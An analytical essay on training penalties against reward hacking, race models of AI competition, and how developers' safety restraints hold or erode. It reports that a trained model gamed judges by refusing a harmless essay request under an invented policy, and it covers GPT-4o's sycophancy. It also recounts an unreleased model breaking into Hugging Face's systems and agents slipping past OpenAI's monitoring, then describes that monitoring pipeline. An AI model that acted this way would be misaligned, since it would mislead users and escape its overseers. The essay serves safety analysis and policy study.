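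To test the penalty, they used the largest of these judges and a model with eight billion parameters, and tried KL weights of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. Reward hacking was similar at every weight. They note that a 2023 study by Gao and colleagues also found no measurable benefit from the penalty under a gold-standard judge.

The formula makes this less surprising. At β = 0.1, a reward advantage of one unit multiplies an answer's odds by 22,000, so a hack that starts out rare can still become the most common answer. The test doesn't rule out that a weight of 1 would have worked, but Huang and colleagues' results suggest that the model might then have learned very little.

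In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, by contrast, the penalty helped a great deal with an ordinary reward model. The two results may differ because of the reward models, the weights or the length of training. A penalty that only slows a model down will look effective if training stops early, and Liu and colleagues trained for up to 1,200 steps. They tested the penalty with only one judge and one trained model, so their result shows only that the penalty can fail.

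In another experiment, Liu and colleagues trained models without a KL penalty, using small judges that reasoned before scoring. The resulting models scored highly even with the large judge. One had learned to hack the judges by refusing a harmless request for an essay, inventing a policy that banned essays, and then praising its own refusal. It beat the baseline model about 90% of the time on a well-known creative writing test judged by another language model. A strong KL penalty might have prevented the hack, because the original model would rarely write such text, but Liu and colleagues didn't test that.

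Some hacks incur only a small KL penalty because they change few tokens. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) studies training without an answer key, in which a model receives a reward when its answer matches the majority of its own attempts. The model can get that reward by giving the same trivial answer every time. If doing so requires doubling the probability of each of five tokens, the penalty is about 3.5β. Changing a thousand tokens of reasoning by the same amount would incur a penalty of about 690β. The paper proposes removing the final answer from the training signal, so that the model can make its answers agree only by changing its reasoning, where the penalty grows with length.

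The KL penalty can be tiny for a one-word change that makes safe advice dangerous, yet large for a harmless change of style across a long answer. Cohen and colleagues raised a further theoretical concern that a learned reference model may itself permit bad behaviour in new situations.

### Pessimism about unfamiliar answers

A penalty based on uncertainty can do better than a KL penalty, at least when a system only has to choose among finished answers. In best-of-N selection, a language model writes N answers to a question and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. A larger N makes it more likely that the set includes a good answer, but also that it includes one the reward model scores too highly, so accuracy often rises with N at first and then falls.

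Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, reduce this problem by lowering the scores of unfamiliar answers. Their method works as follows:

1. They take a layer inside the reward model, which represents each answer as a list of numbers.
2. They train a small second network to predict those numbers for typical answers.
3. When the system has to choose, they measure the second network's prediction error on each candidate. A large error suggests that the answer is unlike the typical ones.
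4. They subtract this error, times a weight λ, from the reward model's score and pick the answer with the highest result.

This is the general form of a pessimism penalty, with prediction error as the measure of uncertainty. Yu and colleagues trained the second network only on answers to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They tested the method on new GSM8K problems, harder mathematics problems (MATH-500) and varied reasoning tasks (BigBench-Hard). The table shows the percentage of correct answers at the best N and at N = 512.

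| Test | Reward model: best N | Reward model: N = 512 | Both: best N | Both: N = 512 | Penalty only: best N | Penalty only: N = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 | 71.5 | 82.6 | 81.1 | 81.3 | 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 12.3 | 10.1 | 13.6 | 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3 | 1.7 | 18.5 | 11.0 | 22.9 | 22.1 |

On GSM8K, the penalty raised accuracy at N = 512 by almost 10 percentage points and removed most of the decline. In one example, a long, elaborate wrong answer dropped from first place to 996th among 1,000 candidates. On the other two tests, the system did best when it ignored the reward model and chose the most familiar answer. That result reflects the reward model's weakness on unfamiliar problems as much as the penalty's strength.

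The method wasn't very sensitive to the penalty weight. On GSM8K, accuracy at N = 512 was 71.2% with no penalty, 80.2% with a weight of 0.6 and 81.0% with 0.8. At 1.0, which in this test meant using the penalty alone, it was 79.8%.

The choice of uncertainty measure mattered more. When the second network predicted the outputs of a random network instead of the reward model's own features, accuracy at a weight of 0.8 was only 74.9%. Making the second network more accurate also tended to worsen results, because its prediction errors on unusual answers became too small to distinguish them from ordinary ones.

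Yu and colleagues criticize an earlier method that keeps the whole distribution of selected answers close to the original model's. They argue that it is too conservative because it treats all unusual answers alike, whether or not the reward model is likely to misjudge them. Their own penalty only partly avoids this problem, since a correct answer in an unfamiliar style can also produce a large prediction error.

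In these tests, the penalty raised accuracy, so a developer who cared only about performance would keep it. The gain may not carry over to training. Best-of-N selection only chooses among answers that an unchanged model has written. A model in training would adapt to the penalised score over thousands of updates, and it might learn to write answers that exploit errors in both the reward model and the second network. Yu and colleagues didn't test this. Their tasks also have short, checkable answers and a standard format, which makes familiarity a better sign of quality than it would be in open-ended research.

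### What closed laboratories do not disclose

Almost all of this evidence comes from academics and from companies that release their models' weights. *DAPO* states that the reports on OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 left out key training details, making the results hard to reproduce.

DeepSeek described V3.2 as comparable to OpenAI's GPT-5, so a developer can evidently get close to the best models of late 2025 with little or no KL penalty in mathematics. That doesn't show what OpenAI, Anthropic or Google did. They may use a strong penalty only for some tasks, or rely on different restraints.

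An outsider would need to know five things to judge how tightly a closed model was held to its reference: the penalty weight for each kind of task, the scale of the rewards, the KL estimator, which model served as the reference, and how often the developer reset it. A developer could truthfully say that it uses a KL penalty while resetting the reference so often that the final model ends up far from the original.

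## Why competition could push developers to weaken a penalty

Outsiders can't check how strict a penalty the closed laboratories use, but they can ask which way competition would push it. The argument that competition weakens penalties runs as follows:

1. A strict penalty lowers performance by an amount that developers can measure.
2. Customers and investors see performance and pay for it.
3. The harm that the penalty prevents is rare, arrives late or falls mostly on other people.
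4. The penalty weight is cheap to change and hard for outsiders to see.
5. A developer that lowers the weight therefore gains on its rivals, and they lower theirs to keep up.

Whether a penalty lowers performance depends on its weight. A moderate penalty often raised scores in offline learning and in choosing among finished answers, so a firm that cared only about performance would keep it in those settings. Competition pushes the weight towards the value that scores best, which is zero only for some tasks. The pressure to weaken a penalty therefore applies to any strictness a developer adds beyond that value to prevent harm.

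The market determines what customers and investors reward. How much a developer pays for harm depends partly on how often the harm occurs, which is a technical matter, and partly on how courts, contracts and insurers assign liability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. It gives the example of AI-made intimate images, where the victims suffer harm that the developer doesn't.

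How easily a developer can change the penalty's weight also depends on the system's technical design. If the system applies the penalty while choosing among answers, the developer can change one number in a running product. A KL penalty acts during training, so a new weight takes effect only with the next training run. But whether outsiders can see the weight depends mostly on disclosure rules, which governments or customers could change.

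### An invented example

Suppose that relaxing the penalty earns a firm 5 units and adds 0.001 to the chance of an accident. The accident would cost the firm 1,000 units and society as a whole, including the firm, 100,000. The firm gains 5 units and expects to lose 0.001 × 1,000 = 1, so it relaxes the penalty. Society expects to lose 0.001 × 100,000 = 100 units, which is 20 times the 5 units the firm gains.

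The firm would keep the penalty if an accident cost it more than 5,000, which is 5% of the total harm. Liability can impose that cost, but only if the firm can pay and somebody can trace the accident to it.

| Situation | Firm's gain from relaxing | Firm's expected loss | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 5 | 1 | Relax |
| Firm pays a tenth of the total harm | 5 | 10 | Keep |
| Firm owes the full 100,000 but owns only 3,000 | 5 | 3 | Relax |
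| A better method shrinks the performance gap | 0.8 | 1 | Keep |

The last row shows why methods that reduce the performance lost to caution are important. If researchers can cut the performance gap from 5 units to less than 1, the firm will keep the penalty because doing so serves its own interests, and no outsider will have to inspect the penalty's weight.

A shared rule works differently. Suppose the firm gains the 5 units by taking business from its only rival, which faces the same choice. The table shows the firm's result relative to what it would get if both kept the penalty.

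| | Rival keeps the penalty | Rival relaxes it |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm keeps the penalty** | 0 | −5 |
| **Firm relaxes it** | +4 | −1 |

Relaxing the penalty leaves a firm 4 units better off whatever its rival does, so both firms relax it. Neither then wins business from the other, and each bears an expected accident loss of 1. Both would be better off under a rule that held them to the strict penalty, and society would avoid an expected loss of 200. But someone who can check the penalty's weight has to enforce the rule. If inspectors catch one breach in ten, the fine has to exceed 40 units to outweigh the 4 a firm gains by cheating.

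Whether the firms support such a rule depends on where the 5 units come from. If a more capable product creates new business instead of taking a rival's, the rule leaves each firm 4 units worse off, and both have a reason to oppose it.

### Models of a race

Economists and AI researchers have formally modeled similar choices about safety precautions or the speed of development. None of these models includes a penalty weight, but weakening a penalty is one way to trade safety for a competitive advantage.

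*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team draws a capability at random between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to the other teams, where e measures the enmity between them. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

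If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, a team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of watching another team win is worth s × e. The cut also adds a risk of ε in the one case in n where the team would have won anyway. Gain and loss balance at

$$s=\frac{\mu}{e\,n}$$

or at full safety if this exceeds 1. With µ = 1 and e = 1, two teams choose a safety level of 1/2 and five teams choose 1/5, so the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 80%. If enmity between two teams falls to 0.5, both choose full safety.

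More information increases the risk of disaster in this model. If the two teams in the first example know their own capabilities, the risk rises from 50% to 67%. Armstrong and colleagues also describe a "ratchet effect", in which each team cuts its precautions slightly in response to the others until no team gains by cutting further.

Their teams choose once and can't react to what rivals do later. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can react. At every moment, each firm chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and its capability grows at that speed. Safety research advances at a fixed speed g, which is below 1. There is no risk while the more capable firm stays at or below the level safety research has reached. Above that level, a disaster can happen at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits. Before a disaster, a firm's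 profit grows with its own capability at rate α and shrinks with its rival's at a smaller rate β. Development costs nothing.

Fudenberg and Koh look for equilibria, in which neither firm can gain by changing only its own strategy. They mainly compare racing at all times with a strategy they call pacing, in which tied firms advance at the same rate as safety research and a leader may wait for its rival. The result depends on the effective hazard, which is the constant rate of disaster that would make racing from the safe level exactly as attractive as it is under the actual, changing rate.

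| Effective hazard | Result |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing is an equilibrium, and lasting joint pacing is not |
| Between the two limits | Racing and pacing are both equilibria |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing is an equilibrium, and racing is not |

The limits come from comparing the danger of racing with the profit growth it brings. When both firms race instead of pacing, each firm's profit grows faster by (1 − g)(α − β), because its own progress raises its profit more than its rival's progress lowers it. If the hazard is below this amount, both firms prefer racing even to a joint slowdown. A firm that slows down alone gives up (1 − g)α of growth, so slowing down against a rival that never does is worthwhile only if the hazard exceeds that larger amount.

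With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the limits are 0.5 and 1. In an example from Fudenberg and Koh, the effective hazard is 0.9 and one firm starts slightly ahead. If its rival never stops racing, the leading firm earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit by waiting for the rival to catch up and then racing, and 0.3448 by racing immediately, so it races immediately. But if the rival would also slow down after catching up, waiting is the better choice. The same hazard can therefore lead to a race or to restraint, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

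Above the upper limit, a leader gains by briefly staying at the safe level even if its rival keeps racing, because the time without risk is worth more than the lead it gives up. The risk depends only on the most capable system, so a follower can't reduce it by doing the same.

Joint racing is the only possible outcome for firms that start level at the safe limit if two conditions hold. The hazard has to be below the lower limit, and the firms must care little enough about the future that

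$$r+\lambda^{\text{eff}}>\frac{\alpha^2+\beta^2}{\alpha-\beta}$$

where r is the rate at which they discount future profits and λ^eff is the effective hazard. In the example, the right side is 5. Without this second condition, Fudenberg and Koh can't rule out more complicated arrangements in which firms reward or punish each other's past behaviour.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, secrecy makes restraint harder. If a firm's progress becomes visible to its rival only after a delay, the firm can race secretly and gain a lead before the rival can respond. When the hazard never reaches the upper limit, firms can sustain joint pacing only if the delay is short enough. The apparent conflict with Armstrong and colleagues arises because their teams could use information only to decide how much safety to give up, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms can also use it to detect cheating and respond.

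An agreement on penalty weights would probably be more fragile than one on speed. Rivals can tell that a model is faster once a firm releases it, but the firm might never reveal that it lowered a penalty weight. Rivals would see only better performance, which could have many causes.

### Whether a larger disaster deters anyone

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, greater danger favours restraint. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches the opposite conclusion for a race with one large prize. Two players decide when to deploy a system that is safe with probability π. The leader pays an investment cost I. If the system is safe, the leader receives its value V and, in the simplest case, the follower gets nothing. If it is unsafe, both players lose D.

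Suppose π = 0.9, I = 1 and D = 1,000. The leader's expected payoff is 0.9V − 100 − 1, and the follower's is −100. Both bear the expected loss of 100, so leading is better than following once V exceeds about 1.1. But the leader expects a net gain only if V exceeds about 112. Between those values, each player deploys at an expected loss because it assumes the other will deploy anyway. Tan calls this range, which widens as D increases, the "suicide region".

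The disagreement is over whether one firm's restraint changes the total risk. Tan's players can't lower the chance of disaster by waiting, because the rival then deploys an equally dangerous system, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's leader can lower it by slowing down. Most accidents that a penalty might prevent seem closer to Fudenberg and Koh's case, since a firm that keeps its own agents cautious prevents accidents by those agents even if a rival's agents stay reckless. Tan's argument is stronger for a catastrophe that any one developer could cause for everyone.

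Tan's remedies include liability that falls only on the firm that deployed the system. This cost doesn't cancel out, so it can deter deployment. Sharing the prize also helps, because a follower that expects a good share has less reason to go first. An equal split removes the advantage of leading.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to quantify a race between three laboratories. Arriving early improves a laboratory's odds of winning a commercial prize, and each laboratory counts only its own share of the danger that its speed adds. In the main scenario, the laboratories take 18 months to go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximised their joint payoff, they would take 69 months, with a 4.1% chance of catastrophe.

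The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then set the strength of the contest so that the model's laboratories would choose to go that fast, so the model doesn't show that real laboratories are racing this hard. It is more useful for comparing remedies. When one laboratory adopts the slower pace alone, the other two slow only part of the way, and the industry gets much less safety than if the rule applied to all three.

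### How a weak rule can lower safety

A shared rule has to cover the right firms. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer of a general-purpose system and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use. The developer raises the system's safety from zero, and the specialist can then raise it further. Each firm's cost is the square of the safety it adds. The finished product earns revenue equal to its safety level, so customers in this model pay for safety.

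Suppose the firms split the revenue equally. With no regulation, each adds 0.25 to the product's safety level, bringing it to 0.5, and each makes 0.25 − 0.0625 = 0.1875.

Now suppose a regulator requires the specialist to deliver a safety level of at least 0.49. The product already exceeds this level, but the requirement lowers its safety from 0.5 to 0.49. This happens because the developer can now add nothing and leave the specialist to meet the requirement alone. The specialist still makes a small profit of 0.0049, spending 0.2401 to earn 0.245. The developer earns 0.245 at no cost, more than its earlier 0.1875.

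Safety can fall further. With these numbers, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 makes it profitable for the developer to stop contributing, so safety drops to the minimum. Laufer and colleagues prove that for every version of this game in which the two firms share the revenue, some weak rule of this kind backfires.

Rules that bind both firms can raise both safety and profits. If the developer has to bring safety to 0.5 and the specialist has to bring it to 1, each adds 0.5 and makes a profit of 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25. Safety doubles, and both firms earn more than before. They couldn't have reached this result with a promise alone, because once the developer had done its part, the specialist would gain by adding less. The rule makes the promise binding, which may be one reason some firms ask for regulation.

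This model concerns a supplier and its customer, so it doesn't show that weak rules make rivals less safe. But the same problem could arise with a penalty if the law required caution only from companies that build products on a language model. The language model's developer might then relax its penalty and leave those companies to add filters and human checks.

### An experiment with human players

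The models assume that firms calculate their best strategy. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave in a similar game. Each participant played a company in a technology race against one other person. The main analysis included 338 of the 340 online participants who completed the experiment.

In every round, both players chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The choices also earned small payments:

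| Own choice | Rival chose Safe | Rival chose Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players shared the prize. A player who won or tied could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

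Choosing Unsafe once was enough to win against a rival who always chose Safe. Over nine rounds, the expected length of the game, two players who always chose Safe would each earn 59 units. With the maximum risk at 90%, a player who chose Unsafe once against such a rival would have a 10% chance of a setback but would still expect about 99 units. If both players always chose Unsafe, each would expect only about 7 units.

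Participants chose Unsafe about 58% of the time from the second round on. The rate was 64% in the group with a maximum risk of 10%, and 56% in both the 60% and 90% groups. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but found no difference. Participants' appetite for risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, didn't predict their behaviour either.

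The title's claim about falling behind comes from a later, unplanned analysis. Fernández Domingos and Han don't give a single figure for how much more often players chose Unsafe when behind. In their most detailed regression, each step behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third, but only when both players had chosen Safe in the previous round. After such a round, a player with a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe when level would have about a 57% chance when one step behind.

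This is weak evidence. The effect was only just statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the regression left out players' first choices. A simpler regression gave the opposite result, with players who were ahead slightly more likely to choose Unsafe. Winners also chose Unsafe more often than losers, though this is partly because Unsafe moves are faster.

The rival's last move was a better predictor. In the same detailed regression, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen it, which would raise a 50% chance to about 65%. This supports the last step of the erosion argument, that firms relax their caution when rivals do. But the analysis can't prove that one player's choice caused the other's, because both depended on what had happened earlier in the game.

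### When caution sells

These games leave out much of what shapes a real company's choice. The experiment had only two players, small stakes and no harm to bystanders. In the formal models, firms know how dangerous each choice is, while real developers disagree about this and can't measure it. Most of the models assume that caution always slows a firm down. None includes employees who might resign or customers who might leave after a visible failure.

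Competition could also favor a strict penalty, because many customers care about reliability as well as capability. Suppose a company uses an AI agent to process 10,000 invoices a month, and the agent gets one in 200 wrong, or 50 a month. If a stricter penalty halves the errors and each error costs 10 units to fix, the stricter agent is worth 250 units a month more to this customer. A developer that relaxed the penalty to do better on a benchmark could lose the sale.

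*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) develops this idea in a model of the AI supply chain. Firms that build products on a language model want it to be safer because they bear some of the costs when it fails. Competition among those firms generally leads to more investment in safety, so competition need not reduce caution at every level of an industry. But the analysis leaves out catastrophic risks and assumes that no newcomer disrupts the market.

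Some business reporting supports the commercial case for safety. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Anthropic's emphasis on safety had reassured corporate buyers that its models were less risky than competitors' models. An earlier Fortune profile said Anthropic had established itself as "the AI company for business" and discussed its safety work under the heading "Safety leads to sales". The profile also noted that performance rankings in the industry can change overnight. But in a February interview reported by Fortune (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was under "an incredible amount of commercial pressure" and that its safety work made this harder.

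Both pressures can be real, because they concern different harms. A customer who sees 50 errors a month can compare suppliers and pay for fewer. The accident in the invented example has a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening, and 99% of its cost falls on people other than the firm. Few customers would see such an accident, and most of its victims might not be customers. Customers also can't see the penalty weight, so a buyer who wanted protection from rare accidents would have to rely on the developer's reputation.

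A penalty that prevents routine errors may also prevent some rare disasters, so customers who pay for fewer routine errors also get some protection against disasters without knowing it. But they pay only for strictness that reduces the errors they notice. If preventing rare disasters takes a stricter penalty, the firm again loses sales because of the extra strictness and gains little in return.

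## What developers have done, and what keeps caution in place

No company has publicly said that its leading AI product uses an explicit uncertainty penalty of the kind theorists propose. The closest match is the KL penalty, but the closed laboratories disclose too little about theirs for outsiders to tell whether commercial pressure has changed it. The available cases therefore concern other restraints that slow a developer or reduce a model's performance, such as a reward signal, a promise to pause or a monitoring system. They are only analogies for a pessimism penalty, but they show who changes a restraint, why, and how soon anyone notices.

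### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the training had changed. OpenAI rates a model's answers with several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The weight of each signal shapes how the model behaves. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the influence of what it calls its primary signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

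A restraint can weaken like this even if nobody lowers its weight. Suppose the primary signal gives an honest answer 1 point and a flattering one 0.8, while users' ratings give them 0.4 and 0.9. If the developer adds the ratings at half weight, the honest answer scores 1 + 0.2 = 1.2 and the flattering one scores 0.8 + 0.45 = 1.25, so training switches to favouring flattery. A pessimism penalty could lose its effect in the same way if a developer kept λ fixed but added a new reward for bold actions.

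Before the launch, some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, so it had only the testers' impressions to weigh against these results. It launched the model, and later wrote that "this was the wrong call". Developers who choose a penalty weight by measured reward also risk overlooking a problem that they don't measure.

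By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving, and that night it changed the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. It later promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let problems such as deception or unreliability block a launch even when user trials look good.

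The case fits part of the erosion argument, since a measure of what customers like outweighed a restraint on harm. But OpenAI doesn't mention competitors or describe a decision to relax the restraint. It also calls its explanation an early assessment and reports no experiment that isolates the effect of the ratings. OpenAI could reverse the change quickly because the harm showed up in ordinary conversations within two days. It would not have had that signal if the harm had taken months to appear or had arisen only when a model had unusual powers.

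### Safeguards that depend on rivals

Competition appears more openly in developers' policies on dangerous capabilities. These policies restrict when a company may train or release a model, rather than adding a penalty to the model's training.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, in its version of April 2025, requires safeguards before the company releases a model that could help cause severe harm, for example through biological weapons. If a rival releases such a model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements for that type of risk. It must first do four things:

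- confirm rigorously that the rival has done so
- judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- announce the change publicly
- keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support that claim

Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when OpenAI published it. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would revise the framework, but on 1 September it was still using the existing version to classify a new model.

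The last condition prevents a race in which two developers that both follow it lower their safeguards step by step, because each has to stay stricter than the other. A third developer with no such policy can still lower the minimum for both. If two firms had safeguards rated 80 out of 100 and a newcomer released a similar model with safeguards rated 20, each firm could lower its own to just above 20.

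Only the condition about overall risk would then stop them, and OpenAI makes that judgement itself. The judgement can also go wrong when many firms make it separately. If ten developers each added half a percentage point to the yearly chance of a disaster, each might call its own share negligible, but together they would add about five points. Still, the clause only gives permission, so it isn't evidence that OpenAI has lowered a safeguard.

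Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) repeated a 2023 promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company had committed to pausing if it couldn't put those measures in place in time. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. Semafor reported that an Anthropic executive saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no single company could slow down without government involvement.

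Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, gives the full argument. Total risk depends on every developer. If one pauses while others carry on with weak protections, the least careful developers set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this has not happened yet, which means it gave up the commitment in anticipation of the pressure. Like Tan's argument, Anthropic's is stronger for a catastrophe that any developer could cause than for accidents with its own agents.

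Some promises in the policy still depend on what rivals do. The first two in the table apply only to models that could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at a competitive cost, or that accompany a dramatic acceleration of AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic is clearly ahead | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
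| All competitors with such models can make that argument | To match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and delay if necessary |
| One competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could afford | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| A close competitor is careless | No specific promise, though Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases |

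Race models predict the most pressure in the last situation. The promises in the first two rows resemble the pacing strategy in Fudenberg and Koh's model, and announcing them could help by changing what rivals expect. But a firm needs to know how careful its rivals are, and Anthropic admits that it often won't have enough information to tell which situation it is in.

The new policy has some internal checks. If a decision to go ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals would create the risk anyway, Anthropic's board and a separate oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, must both approve the risk report. The company must also explain how it compared itself with competitors. It also publishes a list of safety goals and concedes that work on them can conflict with "immediate competitive and commercial priorities".

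This is the most direct evidence that competition weakens restraints, because the developer gives competition as the reason. But it concerns a promise to stop, and a company that drops that promise could still train its models to act cautiously.

Anthropic would prefer that third parties govern all the leading developers. Companies have also discussed voluntary limits on speed. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* reported in October 2026 that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had described three proposals from these discussions to employees. It predicted that OpenAI would find it hard to get every leading developer to agree.

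### When developers accepted a cost

OpenAI, by contrast, became more cautious in the summer of 2026. During testing, one of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In early August, OpenAI also found that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in another upcoming model, Astra. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* required it to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards.

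OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) lists what it did. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models that it meant to release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold while it tested smaller ones. It also extended its monitoring, which works in stages:

1. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token it writes.
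2. If they find something suspicious, they pass it to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and whatever reasoning is available.
3. If those find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they alert the safety, security and research teams.
4. Unless the teams can show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity.

The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power that the monitored models use to generate output. This figure, from OpenAI, excludes computing power used for other purposes, such as updating a model during training, although Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, calls it "a fifth of the machine".

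Monitoring may be easier to keep than a strict training penalty. It makes a model more expensive to develop or run, but it doesn't directly lower the model's scores, so customers comparing products have less reason to object. OpenAI also said it was improving its reward models to discourage unsafe behaviour at more stages of training. This is closer to a penalty than monitoring is, but OpenAI did not publish its weight or say how much it reduces performance.

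These decisions count against a simple version of the erosion argument. OpenAI accepted delays although Anthropic saw no need to pause, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. But OpenAI acted after a failure had already affected another company. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated the model's abilities. A developer may well tighten a restraint after a visible accident and still neglect one whose failures nobody has seen yet.

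OpenAI later concluded that Astra did have critical hacking abilities. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September, this finding led the company to strengthen its safeguards for release rather than abandon the model.

The Chinese company Moonshot gave up some measured performance without waiting for an accident of this kind. It removed material about cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026), this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so Moonshot kept about five-sixths of the improvement over that model.

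Moonshot doesn't seem to have lost its position by removing the data. Sebastian Raschka reported in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that on 3 December the model ranked first among models with public weights on a general index of AI progress. But removing data lowered performance mainly on a skill that Moonshot wanted to limit, whereas a pessimism penalty can lower performance on any task that requires unfamiliar actions. The case shows that a competitive company will sometimes accept a lower test score that others can see, at least when the loss is narrow and the danger is easy to explain.

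### Promises and outside evaluators

Most of the restraints described so far are voluntary. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that in 2025 published or updated frameworks for managing severe risks. The frameworks differ in the risks they cover, how they define dangerous capabilities and what the company must do when a model reaches one. There is little evidence about how well such measures work in practice, partly because few developers report incidents systematically. When a developer decides that a risk is acceptable, there is also no established way for anyone to check that decision before the model is released.

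Voluntary rules can still have an effect, as OpenAI's framework did in August. They protect a penalty weight less well, because the company that writes a framework can also rewrite it. Anthropic revised its policy four times between April and July 2026. Most of those changes were small, and it must publish each one by the date it takes effect. But a change to a training penalty might never appear in such a document.

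Outside evaluators could reveal changes that a company does not publish, if they can see enough. Anthropic's policy allows it to remove details of its training methods from the public version of a risk report. When it uses external reviewers, they receive everything except what the law or Anthropic's legal rights require it to withhold. Reviewers cannot have a financial interest in the company, and they can publish their criticisms if they leave out confidential details. But external review is required only if the report covers an extremely capable model and omits information that matters for judging the risk, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for a review.

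Both companies have also begun to let outside evaluators work inside the company. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic said it had given six staff members of METR, a nonprofit evaluator, access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto their reports. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. These evaluators work within an agreed scope and publish independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

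Such access has exposed gaps in monitoring before. Two researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, spent three weeks examining how OpenAI monitored its internal agents. METR reported in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) that an agent could avoid the monitoring in several ways, and that reinforcement learning runs were not monitored at all when the testing began. OpenAI had given a milder account in August, describing frontier training runs as a main focus of its earlier monitoring but admitting that some runs were not covered. It has since extended the monitoring to every reinforcement learning run of its most capable models.

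An evaluator with this kind of access could probably find out a KL weight, along with the reward scale and reference model needed to interpret it. The public might learn only the evaluator's overall judgement, because the numbers are trade secrets. That could be enough if the evaluator were free to report that a new model was less restrained than the last one. But none of these agreements lets an evaluator make a developer restore a penalty. An evaluator can put pressure on a company by publishing, but the company can decide that the criticism is worth bearing.

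### What the state laws require

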